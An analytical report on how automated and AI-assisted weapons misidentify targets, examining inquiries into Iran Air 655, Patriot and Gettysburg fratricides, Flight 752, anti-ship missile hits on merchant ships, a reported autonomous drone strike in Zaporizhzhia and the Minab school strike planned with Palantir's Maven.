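Recalls provide more evidence about causes. In May 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, recalled about 1,200 cars whose older software could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. The cars may well have failed to recognise thin or unusual objects. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars again because they could drive past stopped school buses with flashing lights. The cars might have failed to recognise the buses' signals, or recognised them but applied the wrong rule, and the two faults would need different repairs.

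### What makes errors countable

Researchers can count the Felixer's mistakes because it stays in one place, covers a strip of ground no more than about four metres long, and photographs every animal that breaks a beam. People can usually identify the animal afterwards. In New South Wales, they recorded only 640 of the 17,425 events as unknown animals. From the photographs, researchers can also count the harmless animals that passed safely. Data on civilian casualties in war lack this kind of figure.

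Regulation also helped, since researchers needed permits to use the poison, and Rickards and colleagues planned to use their Tasmanian results in an application for national registration. The evidence is not fully independent, because John Read, who runs the company developing the Felixer, co-authored four of the trials in the table. But the high error rate for Tasmanian devils came from one of those four, and Wayne and colleagues, who worked for a state agency and a regional conservation body, also found few errors.

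The Baltimore County district could publish the number of false alarms per camera each month, because staff judge every alert that reaches them. Missed guns are much harder to count, since nobody searches the thousands of hours of video in which the software flagged nothing. The public cannot check the known mistake because Omnilert declined to release the image, according to Particle News.

Uber's car recorded far more than either of these systems, down to tenths of a second. The public learned what it recorded because someone died and a federal agency had the power to investigate. If Herzberg had stepped out of the way, the record of the car's changing labels for her would probably have stayed on Uber's computers. Counting only crashes leaves out failures that ended in near misses because of luck or an alert driver, and those failures are the most useful for preventing deaths.

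The patrol craft's owners could copy the Felixer trials by running the craft for a season with its launcher disconnected and saving an image of every ship it examined, including those it classified as harmless. Someone other than the owners would then have to identify each ship. This would be easy for a freighter with a known name and port. It would be hardest for ships that hide their identity, which the owners most want to find.

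## Official inquiries into aircraft and merchant ships hit by automated weapons

Armed forces rarely publish field trials like those of the Felixer, but governments have published inquiries into some of their worst mistakes with automated weapons. These weapons differ in how much they leave to people. A Patriot battery can fire by itself, an anti-ship missile selects a target from the ships its radar detects, and with the combat system on the cruiser Vincennes, the captain decided whether to fire.

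| Date | What the weapon hit | Intended or supposed target | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1982 | Atlantic Conveyor, a British cargo ship | A British warship | 12 |
| July 1988 | Iran Air Flight 655 | An Iranian F-14 fighter | 290 |
| December 1988 | Jagvivek, an Indian freighter | A practice target | 1 |
| March 2003 | A British Tornado | A missile that homes in on radars | 2 |
| April 2003 | A US F/A-18 | A ballistic missile | 1 |
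| January 2020 | Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 | An incoming attacker | 176 |
| December 2024 | A US F/A-18 | An anti-ship cruise missile | 0 |

### How IFF works and fails

An air-defence crew usually sees an aircraft only as a symbol on a screen, with a speed, an altitude and a course. To learn more, the crew can use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that cooperating aircraft answer with a code. IFF has several modes. In Mode III, both civil and military aircraft send a four-digit code that air traffic controllers have assigned. Mode II is for military aircraft. Mode IV is encrypted, so only an aircraft with the right key can answer it.

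Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems can't confirm that an aircraft is hostile. A friendly aircraft may fail to answer because its transponder is broken or switched off, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* points out, or because someone loaded the wrong key. Suppose that 5 per cent of friendly aircraft fail to answer and that enemy missiles never answer. A failure to answer then multiplies the odds that an object is a missile rather than a friendly aircraft by 20. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by the Defense Science Board's rough count, there were 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot units engaged. Starting from those odds, an object that doesn't answer would still be 200 times more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile, and the crew would need strong evidence from its speed and path before firing.

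A civil transponder code is weak evidence that an aircraft is harmless, because a military aircraft can send one as a disguise. An airliner therefore cannot prove with any code that it is harmless.

### Iran Air 655: what the tapes recorded and what the crew reported

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes behind schedule. Civil and military aircraft shared the airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Vincennes shot down the Airbus with two missiles seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people aboard.

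The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team could compare the crew's statements with magnetic tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which combined data from radar, IFF and other ships.

| | On the tapes | In the crew's reports and recollections |
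|---|---|---|
| Altitude at the decision to fire | About 12,400 feet, climbing | Mostly 6,000 to 8,000 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Up to 445 knots |
| IFF | Civil code 6760 in Mode III | Also military code 1100 in Mode II |
| Course | Inside the civil air corridor | Turning to attack |

The crew called the aircraft an F-14 because Iranian F-14s had used the military code before. Fogarty attributed the code to another aircraft. The operator's device received replies from a distance that he had to set by hand. He selected the airliner as it took off and left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so the device was still receiving replies from the airport after the airliner had left. The weather that day could carry radio signals unusually far over the water, and a military aircraft on the ground may have replied. If so, the device displayed a real code and the operator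 matched it to the wrong aircraft.

He announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal network, and another operator put that label on the large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers. One officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody followed up on the warning.

The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. They began when the aircraft was about 15 miles away, and the officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed them on without looking at the display in front of him, which would have shown a climb. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a crew member who was already sure of an attack unconsciously altered the data to fit. Fogarty also thought the crew member might have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or mixed up the two himself. Three other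 people supported the report of a descent, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently. At least one remembered altitude seems to date from after the missiles hit. An air controller recalled 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after impact, as it fell.

A reused track number might have contributed as well. Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474 and then switched to 4131, the number the frigate Sides was using. About three minutes later, a British ship transmitted 4474 for a friendly aircraft over 100 miles away, and an operator on Vincennes briefly called up that track. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that Vincennes later reported for the airliner. The investigators found that the two aircraft had not shared a number at the same time. Someone could still have looked up the airliner's old number, but this is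 only conjecture.

The official record doesn't support the claim by Kahn and colleagues that the crew rejected a correct identification by the Aegis combat system. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. An operator, following standing orders, labelled the airliner "unknown assumed enemy" as it left the Iranian coast. The crew then misreported the airliner's movements, which Aegis had measured correctly.

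*Time*'s headline "Blaming Men Not Machines" was thus a reasonable summary of the findings, but the design of the equipment made the errors easier to make. The large screens showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but not its altitude, which people had to find on a small panel of text. The IFF device did not follow the aircraft that its operator had selected. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into correcting both faults, and Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

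### Whether accurate reports would have saved the airliner

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it. He thought Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat even without the F-14 label or the false altitude, because it came from a military airfield, flew towards the ship and did not answer warnings. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on the data in the combat system.

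Fogarty's view seems more likely. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he waited when the aircraft reached that point, partly because his ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. He was evidently still weighing the evidence. On Sides, 18 miles away, sailors watching the same aircraft thought it was probably carrying pilgrims to Mecca, and their captain judged it no threat to his ship. But Sides was not under attack from gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading for it.

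If Crowe was right, the more serious fault was that the task force's orders treated every aircraft leaving Iran as an assumed enemy, although more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf. An airliner from Bandar Abbas had only minutes to show that it was civilian, by means that its pilots may not have known about. Vincennes broadcast five warnings on a military frequency, which airliners do not normally monitor, and four on the international distress frequency. Some addressed an "Iranian F-14", and others an unidentified aircraft on a stated course and speed. The inquiry concluded that the pilot was probably too busy to listen to the distress frequency, and that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

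Crist promised to correct the rule about aircraft from Iran. Fogarty recommended training crews to recognise airliners in a war zone and asking the UN's civil aviation agency to revise the air routes over the Gulf. Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no change to the rules of engagement. The inquiry's reviewers had proposed one administrative censure, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn, according to a memorandum in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

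### Two aircraft that Patriot took for missiles

The crews of the Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 had less to decide. According to MIT Technology Review, computers classified each object and showed the crew the result as an icon on a screen. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

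Late on 22 March (GMT), two British Tornados were returning to an air base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified one of them as an anti-radiation missile and destroyed it, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the battery's crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. The British government's statement, which The Register (2004) reported, listed the failure of the aircraft's IFF and Patriot's "wide classification criteria" for anti-radiation missiles, without naming a single cause. A Tornado descending quickly towards a base close to the battery evidently met those criteria.

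Much of the error came from a badly chosen target profile, so loose that a landing aircraft matched it. The weapon's crew also made mistakes. They were inexperienced, relied heavily on the technology and lacked equipment that might have helped them recognise the Tornado, according to the British findings reported in The Register (2004).

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk in an F/A-18. The Defense Science Board reports that the system had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other, which must have been White's, as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives a different account, in which the battery was tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist. When a commander ordered the launchers to be ready, the system fired because it was in automatic mode, and the interceptors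 then found White's aircraft with their own radars. A better classifier might have recognised the F/A-18 in the Board's account, but in Scharre's it would not have stopped interceptors already searching for a nonexistent missile. The Board's full report is classified, and its public summary says that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes.

The Los Angeles Times doubted that broken transponders could explain the Patriot incidents, because there had been several. However, the British inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF transponder had failed. The physicist Theodore Postol told the newspaper that Patriot crews never had a reason to fire at an aeroplane, because Iraq's air force was grounded. He was right that any aircraft was unlikely to be hostile, but the batteries fired because their computers had labelled the objects as missiles, which Iraq was still launching.

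The Board was particularly critical of Mode IV, which had performed very poorly in Iraq and in many training exercises. It was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. Air-defence systems also shared too little information, so a battery could be almost alone on the battlefield. The battery's operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That made sense during a heavy missile attack, when people might be too slow to respond, but not when many friendly aircraft were flying.

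The Board recommended repairing Mode IV, setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. More control may not help much if the crew still sees the same icon, gets no transponder reply and has one minute to decide. The corridors look more promising because they do not depend on the battery identifying the aircraft, although a crew would still need to know when an enemy missile was flying through one.

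### Gettysburg and the F-15s over Kuwait

IFF was still a weak point 21 years later. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman from a raid on Yemen. One missile destroyed an aircraft that had started to land, and its two crew members ejected safely. Another missile missed the second aircraft but passed close enough to shake it, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. According to Task & Purpose, the cruiser's crew had mistaken both aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles and had tracked a third friendly aircraft without firing.

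The circumstances partly explain the mistake, since the ships had been in the Red Sea for only a week and the Houthis had attacked them with drones and cruise missiles a few hours earlier. But the crew also had good reason to expect friendly aircraft, because the carrier's own jets were returning.

The Navy's investigation, published a year later, found faults in the cruiser's IFF, its radar and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) adds that the ship's displays showed the jets as unknown contacts despite data to the contrary, and that operators who had just come on watch did not know about the IFF fault. They therefore could not have known that a silent transponder meant very little on that ship. For almost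 five minutes nobody ordered a ceasefire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

In its official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", its term for crew members speaking up when they think a colleague is wrong. The summary does not mention faulty equipment. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the Navy mainly needed better training, but the investigation gives reasons to repair the IFF and to tell each new watch what isn't working.

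In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three US F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti pilot had fired the three missiles from an F/A-18, according to Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", a phrase that suggests a missile battery, according to Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert after Iranian drone attacks and declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026).

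If that is right, a pilot chose the targets, and the case is poor evidence about automated identification. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that US Congressional Research Service figures list all three aircraft as lost to friendly fire, but the figures do not establish how the mistake happened. A published inquiry is hard to find.

### Flight 752 and a radar pointing the wrong way

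Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops. Its air defences prepared for retaliation, but Iran left its airspace open. A few hours later a Boeing 737 of Ukraine International Airlines took off from Tehran for Kyiv, and a short-range missile unit of the Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at it. All 176 people aboard died. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting that it had shot the plane down.

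Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board published its final report in March 2021. According to the report, the unit had moved and its crew had not properly realigned the radar with north, leaving an error of more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but on the operator's screen it seemed to approach Tehran from a different direction. The operator tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He then fired without the permission his orders required.

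An alignment error of this kind rotates the whole radar picture, which changes an aircraft's apparent bearing and course but not its distance, speed or altitude. The operator could still have noticed that the object was climbing like an airliner and checked it against the flights leaving Tehran that morning. The radar had detected the aircraft correctly, and a better classifier might have helped by using the features that the rotation left unchanged. A simpler safeguard would have been to check the alignment against a known landmark or a scheduled flight before loading any missiles.

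Canada, which lost 55 citizens, set up its own forensic team. In June 2021 the team reported that it had found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack, but it called the official Iranian account misleading and superficial. Canada's Transportation Safety Board also criticized the Iranian report for not explaining why the Guards had fired or why the airspace had stayed open. The Canadian team could not examine the missile unit or question its operator, so it could not directly test the claim that the radar was misaligned.

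### The limits of investigating oneself

The force that fired usually holds the best evidence. Only the US Navy had the tapes from the Vincennes, and outsiders could not have shown from the wreckage that the ship's combat system had recorded the airliner climbing. The finding is also credible because it embarrassed the Navy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, officials first said the airliner was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor, but the Navy's own data contradicted each of those points.

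An inquiry of this kind is less convincing when it assigns blame. Fogarty was a senior officer at Central Command, which was responsible for the task force that had approved the shot, and he concluded that the approval was correct. Crowe went further and held Iran principally responsible. Those judgements may be defensible, but they don't follow from the tapes, and the recorded altitude doesn't prove that nobody was negligent.

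Investigators also lacked some evidence. The US Department of Defense report notes that they could not recover what Rogers and his two chief advisers had done at their consoles, so the tapes cannot show which data the three men called up. Iran had not handed over the airliner's flight recorders, and without them the inquiry could only guess what the pilots had heard. In the Iranian inquiry into Flight 752, investigators had the airliner's recorders, which France read out for them, but depended on the armed forces for information about what had happened inside the missile unit.

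None of these inquiries provides an error rate. Fogarty's team reconstructed seven minutes in detail but did not count how many airliners the Navy had labelled "assumed enemy" and then let pass. Such a count might have shown whether other crews often made the same mistake as the crew of Vincennes but did not fire.

### How a missile's radar picks a ship

A radar-guided anti-ship missile selects its target after launch. Before launch, the crew enters the estimated position of the intended target. The missile flies most of the way with its seeker, a small radar in its nose, switched off. The seeker then switches on, sweeps the area where the target should be and selects an echo, and the missile steers towards it.

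An anti-ship missile has to search an area because ships move. A missile flying at 300 metres a second takes five minutes to cover 90 kilometres. In that time a ship doing 20 knots travels about 3 kilometres, and it could go in any direction. Even if the crew knew the target's exact position at launch, it may be anywhere in a circle of about 30 square kilometres. Searching a larger area makes the missile more likely to find the target, but also more likely to find another ship instead.

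Designs differ in how they choose among several echoes. A seeker might take the first one above a set strength, the strongest, or the one nearest the expected position. Strength is a poor guide to what a ship is. For a given radar, the strength of an echo is proportional to

σ / R⁴

where σ is the ship's radar cross-section, a measure of how much signal it reflects, and R is its distance. Suppose a frigate with a cross-section of 10,000 square metres is 10 kilometres away, and a freighter with a cross-section of 40,000 is 12 kilometres away. The freighter's echo is 4 × (10/12)⁴, or about 1.9 times as strong. A seeker that prefers the strongest echo will turn towards the freighter, although it is farther away.

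A simple radar seeker also picks up too little detail to distinguish a warship from a merchant ship. Pulses lasting half a microsecond cannot separate reflections less than 75 metres apart in distance from the seeker, and a beam 4 degrees wide covers about 700 metres of sea at a range of 10 kilometres. A ship therefore appears as one or two echoes, which do not show whether it carries guns, containers or passengers. Some newer missiles use infrared cameras or finer radar to compare a ship's shape with stored profiles, but this method is subject to the recognition problems found in laboratory tests.

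The missile also does not send an IFF query that a merchant ship could answer. For the simplest seekers, the target profile is any large enough echo in the area. A freighter fits that profile, so the crew firing the missile must make sure that none is there.

### Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine navy jets fired two Exocet missiles at a group of British ships that included aircraft carriers. The warships fired chaff, metal-coated strips that produce large false radar echoes. According to the usual British reconstruction, the chaff drew the missiles away from the warships, and the missiles then homed in on Atlantic Conveyor, a requisitioned container ship. The attack and the fire it caused killed 12 men, including the ship's master, Ian North.

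Atlantic Conveyor was carrying helicopters and supplies to a war, which made it a lawful military target rather than a bystander like the passengers of the freighter in the whaling example. The pilots had probably aimed the missiles at a different ship. Atlantic Conveyor's merchant crew were still in danger because of where others had placed them, and the ship had no chaff of its own.

The missiles' seekers seem to have worked as designed. They had no way to select a carrier over a cargo ship, and a missile decoyed away from one ship can still hit another nearby. It is less clear that the chaff caused the loss. Without it, the missiles might have hit a frigate, or they might have locked onto Atlantic Conveyor anyway, since a large container ship reflects a lot of radar energy. The Royal Navy held a board of inquiry, but the board could not examine the missiles to see which echoes they had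 processed. A defender using chaff near merchant ships would have to plan for where a diverted missile will go next.

### Jagvivek

On 11 December 1988, an F/A-18 from the US carrier Constellation fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile in an exercise off the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The Jagvivek, an Indian merchant ship about 76 metres long, had entered the test range, and the missile locked on to it instead of the practice target. The missile carried a dummy warhead, but the impact still killed a member of the crew.

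The authorities had issued a notice warning ships to keep away, but according to the usual account, Jagvivek had left port before receiving it. As with the radio calls from Vincennes, the sender of such a notice can confirm that it went out but not that the people in danger received it.

The missile homed in on the wrong ship, which its seeker probably could not distinguish from the practice target. The people running the exercise could have prevented the death by searching the range with radar or an aircraft just before launch and holding fire if they found an extra ship. It is unclear whether they searched and, if so, why they missed a 76-metre freighter. A full naval report on the accident is hard to find, so most of what is publicly known comes from brief contemporary accounts. These do not give the size of the area the missile was set to search, which would show how far a ship had to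 be from the practice target to be safe.

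## Reports on AI targeting in current wars

The Harpoon missile that hit Jagvivek selected a radar echo in the area it was searching. Some drones now search in a similar way for objects that their software has been trained to recognise in pictures. Armies also use software to help list targets, which people approve and other weapons strike. Civilians have died in both kinds of attack, but official inquiries as detailed as the American report on Iran Air 655 are hard to find for either.

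### The drone at the petrol station

On 6 July 2026, Russian forces launched a small fixed-wing drone and about five others towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. None was transmitting radio signals. One failed to get round a building near the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. It hit the wall of an apartment block and exploded near people sheltering there. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. The drone's software had probably chosen the station's propane tanks as its target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. These accounts draw on an investigation The New York Times released on 24 August.

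Both armies have flown drones with image recognition for two years, but an operator usually chooses the target. The operator marks it on video, and the software steers the drone for the last few seconds, so the attack can continue if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. A drone that also chooses its own target needs no radio link, so the enemy has no signal to jam or trace to the operator. The two kinds of drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer.

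Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that the Zaporizhzhia drones chose their own targets. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Ukrainian officials said that the computer was not encrypted, so experts could read its contents. They found terrain pictures to help the drone keep to its route, and code that they said showed what kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

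The missing antennas suggest that nobody was steering the drone, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone flying a fixed route would not need an antenna either. The minicomputer is also inconclusive, because it could equally run navigation or last-mile software. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was its product, but this does not show what code was on it. The code is therefore the most important evidence, and the newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials and experts for its contents. They belong to one side in the war, although they let reporters see and photograph the hardware.

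It is also unclear how much was recovered from the drone that killed the three people. The reporters saw two unexploded drones, which according to Rzeczpospolita came from earlier attacks. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed them does not appear in the article. The conclusion that the fatal drone chose its own target may therefore depend partly on its resemblance to the others. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. In Rzeczpospolita, she says this is true if the findings hold up, but Hindustan Times and The Insider omit that condition.

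The drone seems to have picked the kind of object its operators wanted and then flown into the apartment building instead, so on present evidence the deaths did not result from a misidentification. If so, a more accurate classifier would not have saved anyone. A misidentification remains possible, because no public record shows what the software was steering towards in its last seconds. It might have mistaken something on the building for a tank.

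The choice of target category matters as much as the miss. The operators sent explosives to a petrol station in a city, where a direct hit on the propane tanks could also have killed people. This is similar to a badly chosen target profile, except that the profile apparently described what the operators meant to hit. The objection is therefore to what they chose to attack rather than how they coded that choice.

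Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that nobody clearly intended the deaths, because the operators selected a category of target and not a victim. The operators did select propane tanks only as a category, but they chose this particular petrol station and could have foreseen that people would be near it. The software only had to find a tank at a place people had already picked, much as an anti-ship missile finds a ship in an area its crew has set.

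### Earlier reports from Bakhmut and Libya

Ukraine may have used autonomous attack drones in mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had once flown to the front in what he called Terminator mode, searching for targets and attacking them by themselves. The test reportedly took place near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. People piloting other drones later inspected the area and found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

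The claim comes from one man, Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones and was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy had a reason to boast, but his story also embarrasses his own government, which makes it somewhat more believable. He said nobody could watch the drones' video. The later flight could therefore show who was dead but not which weapon had killed them. Artillery and piloted drones were also killing people on that stretch of the front.

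Kokhanovskyy also said that the drones would kill everything they saw. With a target profile that broad, they could hardly misidentify anything in the strict sense, because a farmer's van would fit the profile as well as an army truck would. The people who launched them must have counted on the area containing only Russian soldiers, which in terms of Bayes' rule means relying on a high base rate and very little on the classifier's accuracy.

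The evidence from Libya is weaker still. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 quadcopters and other weapons had pursued retreating fighters there in 2020, and that the quadcopters could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not document a case in which a quadcopter chose and killed a person on its own, although news reports often described the episode as the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

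Ukraine has since tested drones that select their own targets in Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, and there are no reports of deaths from those attacks.

### How a school stayed on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The missiles hit the building that US planners had chosen. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

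The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Commercial satellite images show that it had been walled off from the base and given separate entrances, apparently by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school was on Google Maps and had a website, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Стотици убити ирански деца* (2026). The main US military intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

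As early as 2019, at least one American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the targeting database, so the correction never reached the record that planners used. According to New York Times reporting cited by Human Rights Watch, officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, later created the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

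In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the demand left less time to finalise targets. *Five Months After US Bombing of Iranian Elementary School* (Common Dreams, 2026) relays a July CNN report that senior commanders, not wanting to delay the target lists, also bypassed warnings that their database of Iranian targets was badly out of date. If CNN's report is right, the commanders knew that some of their records were unreliable, though perhaps not which ones.

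Even a small share of inaccurate records matters when target lists are long. By the end of March the administration claimed to have struck 11,000 targets. If one record in 1,000 described a place that had since become a school or hospital, about 11 of those targets would have been schools or hospitals.

Planners entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets. Maven, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data so that commanders can plan and coordinate operations in a single view. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day, still listed under its old classification. It is unclear whether Maven's algorithms or its users raised the site's priority.

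Drawing up such a list had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, went further in an interview in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that would be less than two and a half minutes per target. Sankar has a commercial interest in the claim, and other people reviewed the targets afterwards. But two and a half minutes is very little time to compare a recent satellite image with an old description.

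Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not explain why the staff expected this. It looks like automation bias leading to an error of omission, although it isn't clear that the software was designed to give such warnings.

### Cuts to the civilian-harm teams

Another check had existed until shortly before the war. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration set up teams across the Pentagon to reduce civilian harm. They mapped the civilians and civilian buildings around possible targets, assessed whether people were likely to be present and suggested strikes with less risk. The Pentagon hired about 166 people for this work, according to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut their number by roughly 90 per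 cent, to fewer than 20. Centcom's own team went from ten people to one.

Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require a review, but reviews had become routine. The officials attributed the omission to both the cuts and a decision to leave the teams out of planning, so restoring the staff would not by itself have led to a review.

The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake. The school was recognizable from above, so a reviewer with a recent image would have had a good chance of catching it. But at ten minutes a site, one person would need about 167 hours to check 1,000 targets, and ten people would need about 17 hours each. The one remaining member of Centcom's team could not have checked the first day's list in time, even if asked.

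In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general raised concerns about how the department was carrying out its duties on civilian harm, according to Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026). More than 40 senators had asked in March whether, before the war began, the military had drawn up a no-strike list (a register of places it must not attack), but they received no substantive answer. In October Centcom invited technical experts and some foreign allies to a symposium on reducing civilian harm.

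### Whether software was to blame

The strike on the school in Minab is a clear example of acting on an outdated record. The missiles hit the intended coordinates, but the record still listed the school as a naval building. No published evidence suggests that an image classifier misidentified the school.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data that goes into Maven, but added that users often expect such tools to do things the contract does not promise. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. According to a person familiar with the work, it has already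 caught some. The addition is consistent with Palantir's denial, since Maven had not previously been assigned this check. But it also suggests that the check was technically possible, and that neither Palantir nor the Pentagon had made sure that a person or a system was doing it.

Crootof argues that the fault lies with the way the Pentagon chooses targets, whether or not AI was used. She points to an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and to the Kabul strike of 2021. In both, she writes, people interpreted ambiguous information as confirmation of what they already believed. She wrote in April, when much of the speculation was about Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The company had just quarrelled publicly with the Pentagon over the model's military use, but the timing of that quarrel is not evidence of how the school got onto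 the target list.

Details that emerged later support Crootof's main point. The false record was years old, a person had found the error, and no algorithm had stopped the correction from reaching the database. A list compiled by hand from the same database could also have included the school. But she also warns that AI lets bad data do damage faster and on a larger scale, so Maven may still have contributed. If planners had needed an hour for each target, they could not have prepared 1,000 so quickly, and one of them might have looked at the football pitch. It is uncertain whether anyone would have, since the record had gone uncorrected for years when planning was slower.

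In September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported that the United States had failed in its duty to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack, along with another American strike the same day, amounted to a war crime. Reasonable grounds are a lower standard than the proof a criminal court would require. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the US has not publicly accepted responsibility.

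The Pentagon had still not published its own report by mid-October. Analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment within a week of the strike, and their results pointed to American responsibility, according to Antena 3 CNN's Romanian summary of CNN's reporting. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency would examine all the satellite images and other intelligence. A US official told CNN that an independent inquiry had replaced that stage and that the two could not run at once, but one of CNN's sources said they could have. The inquiry's findings reached Centcom in April.

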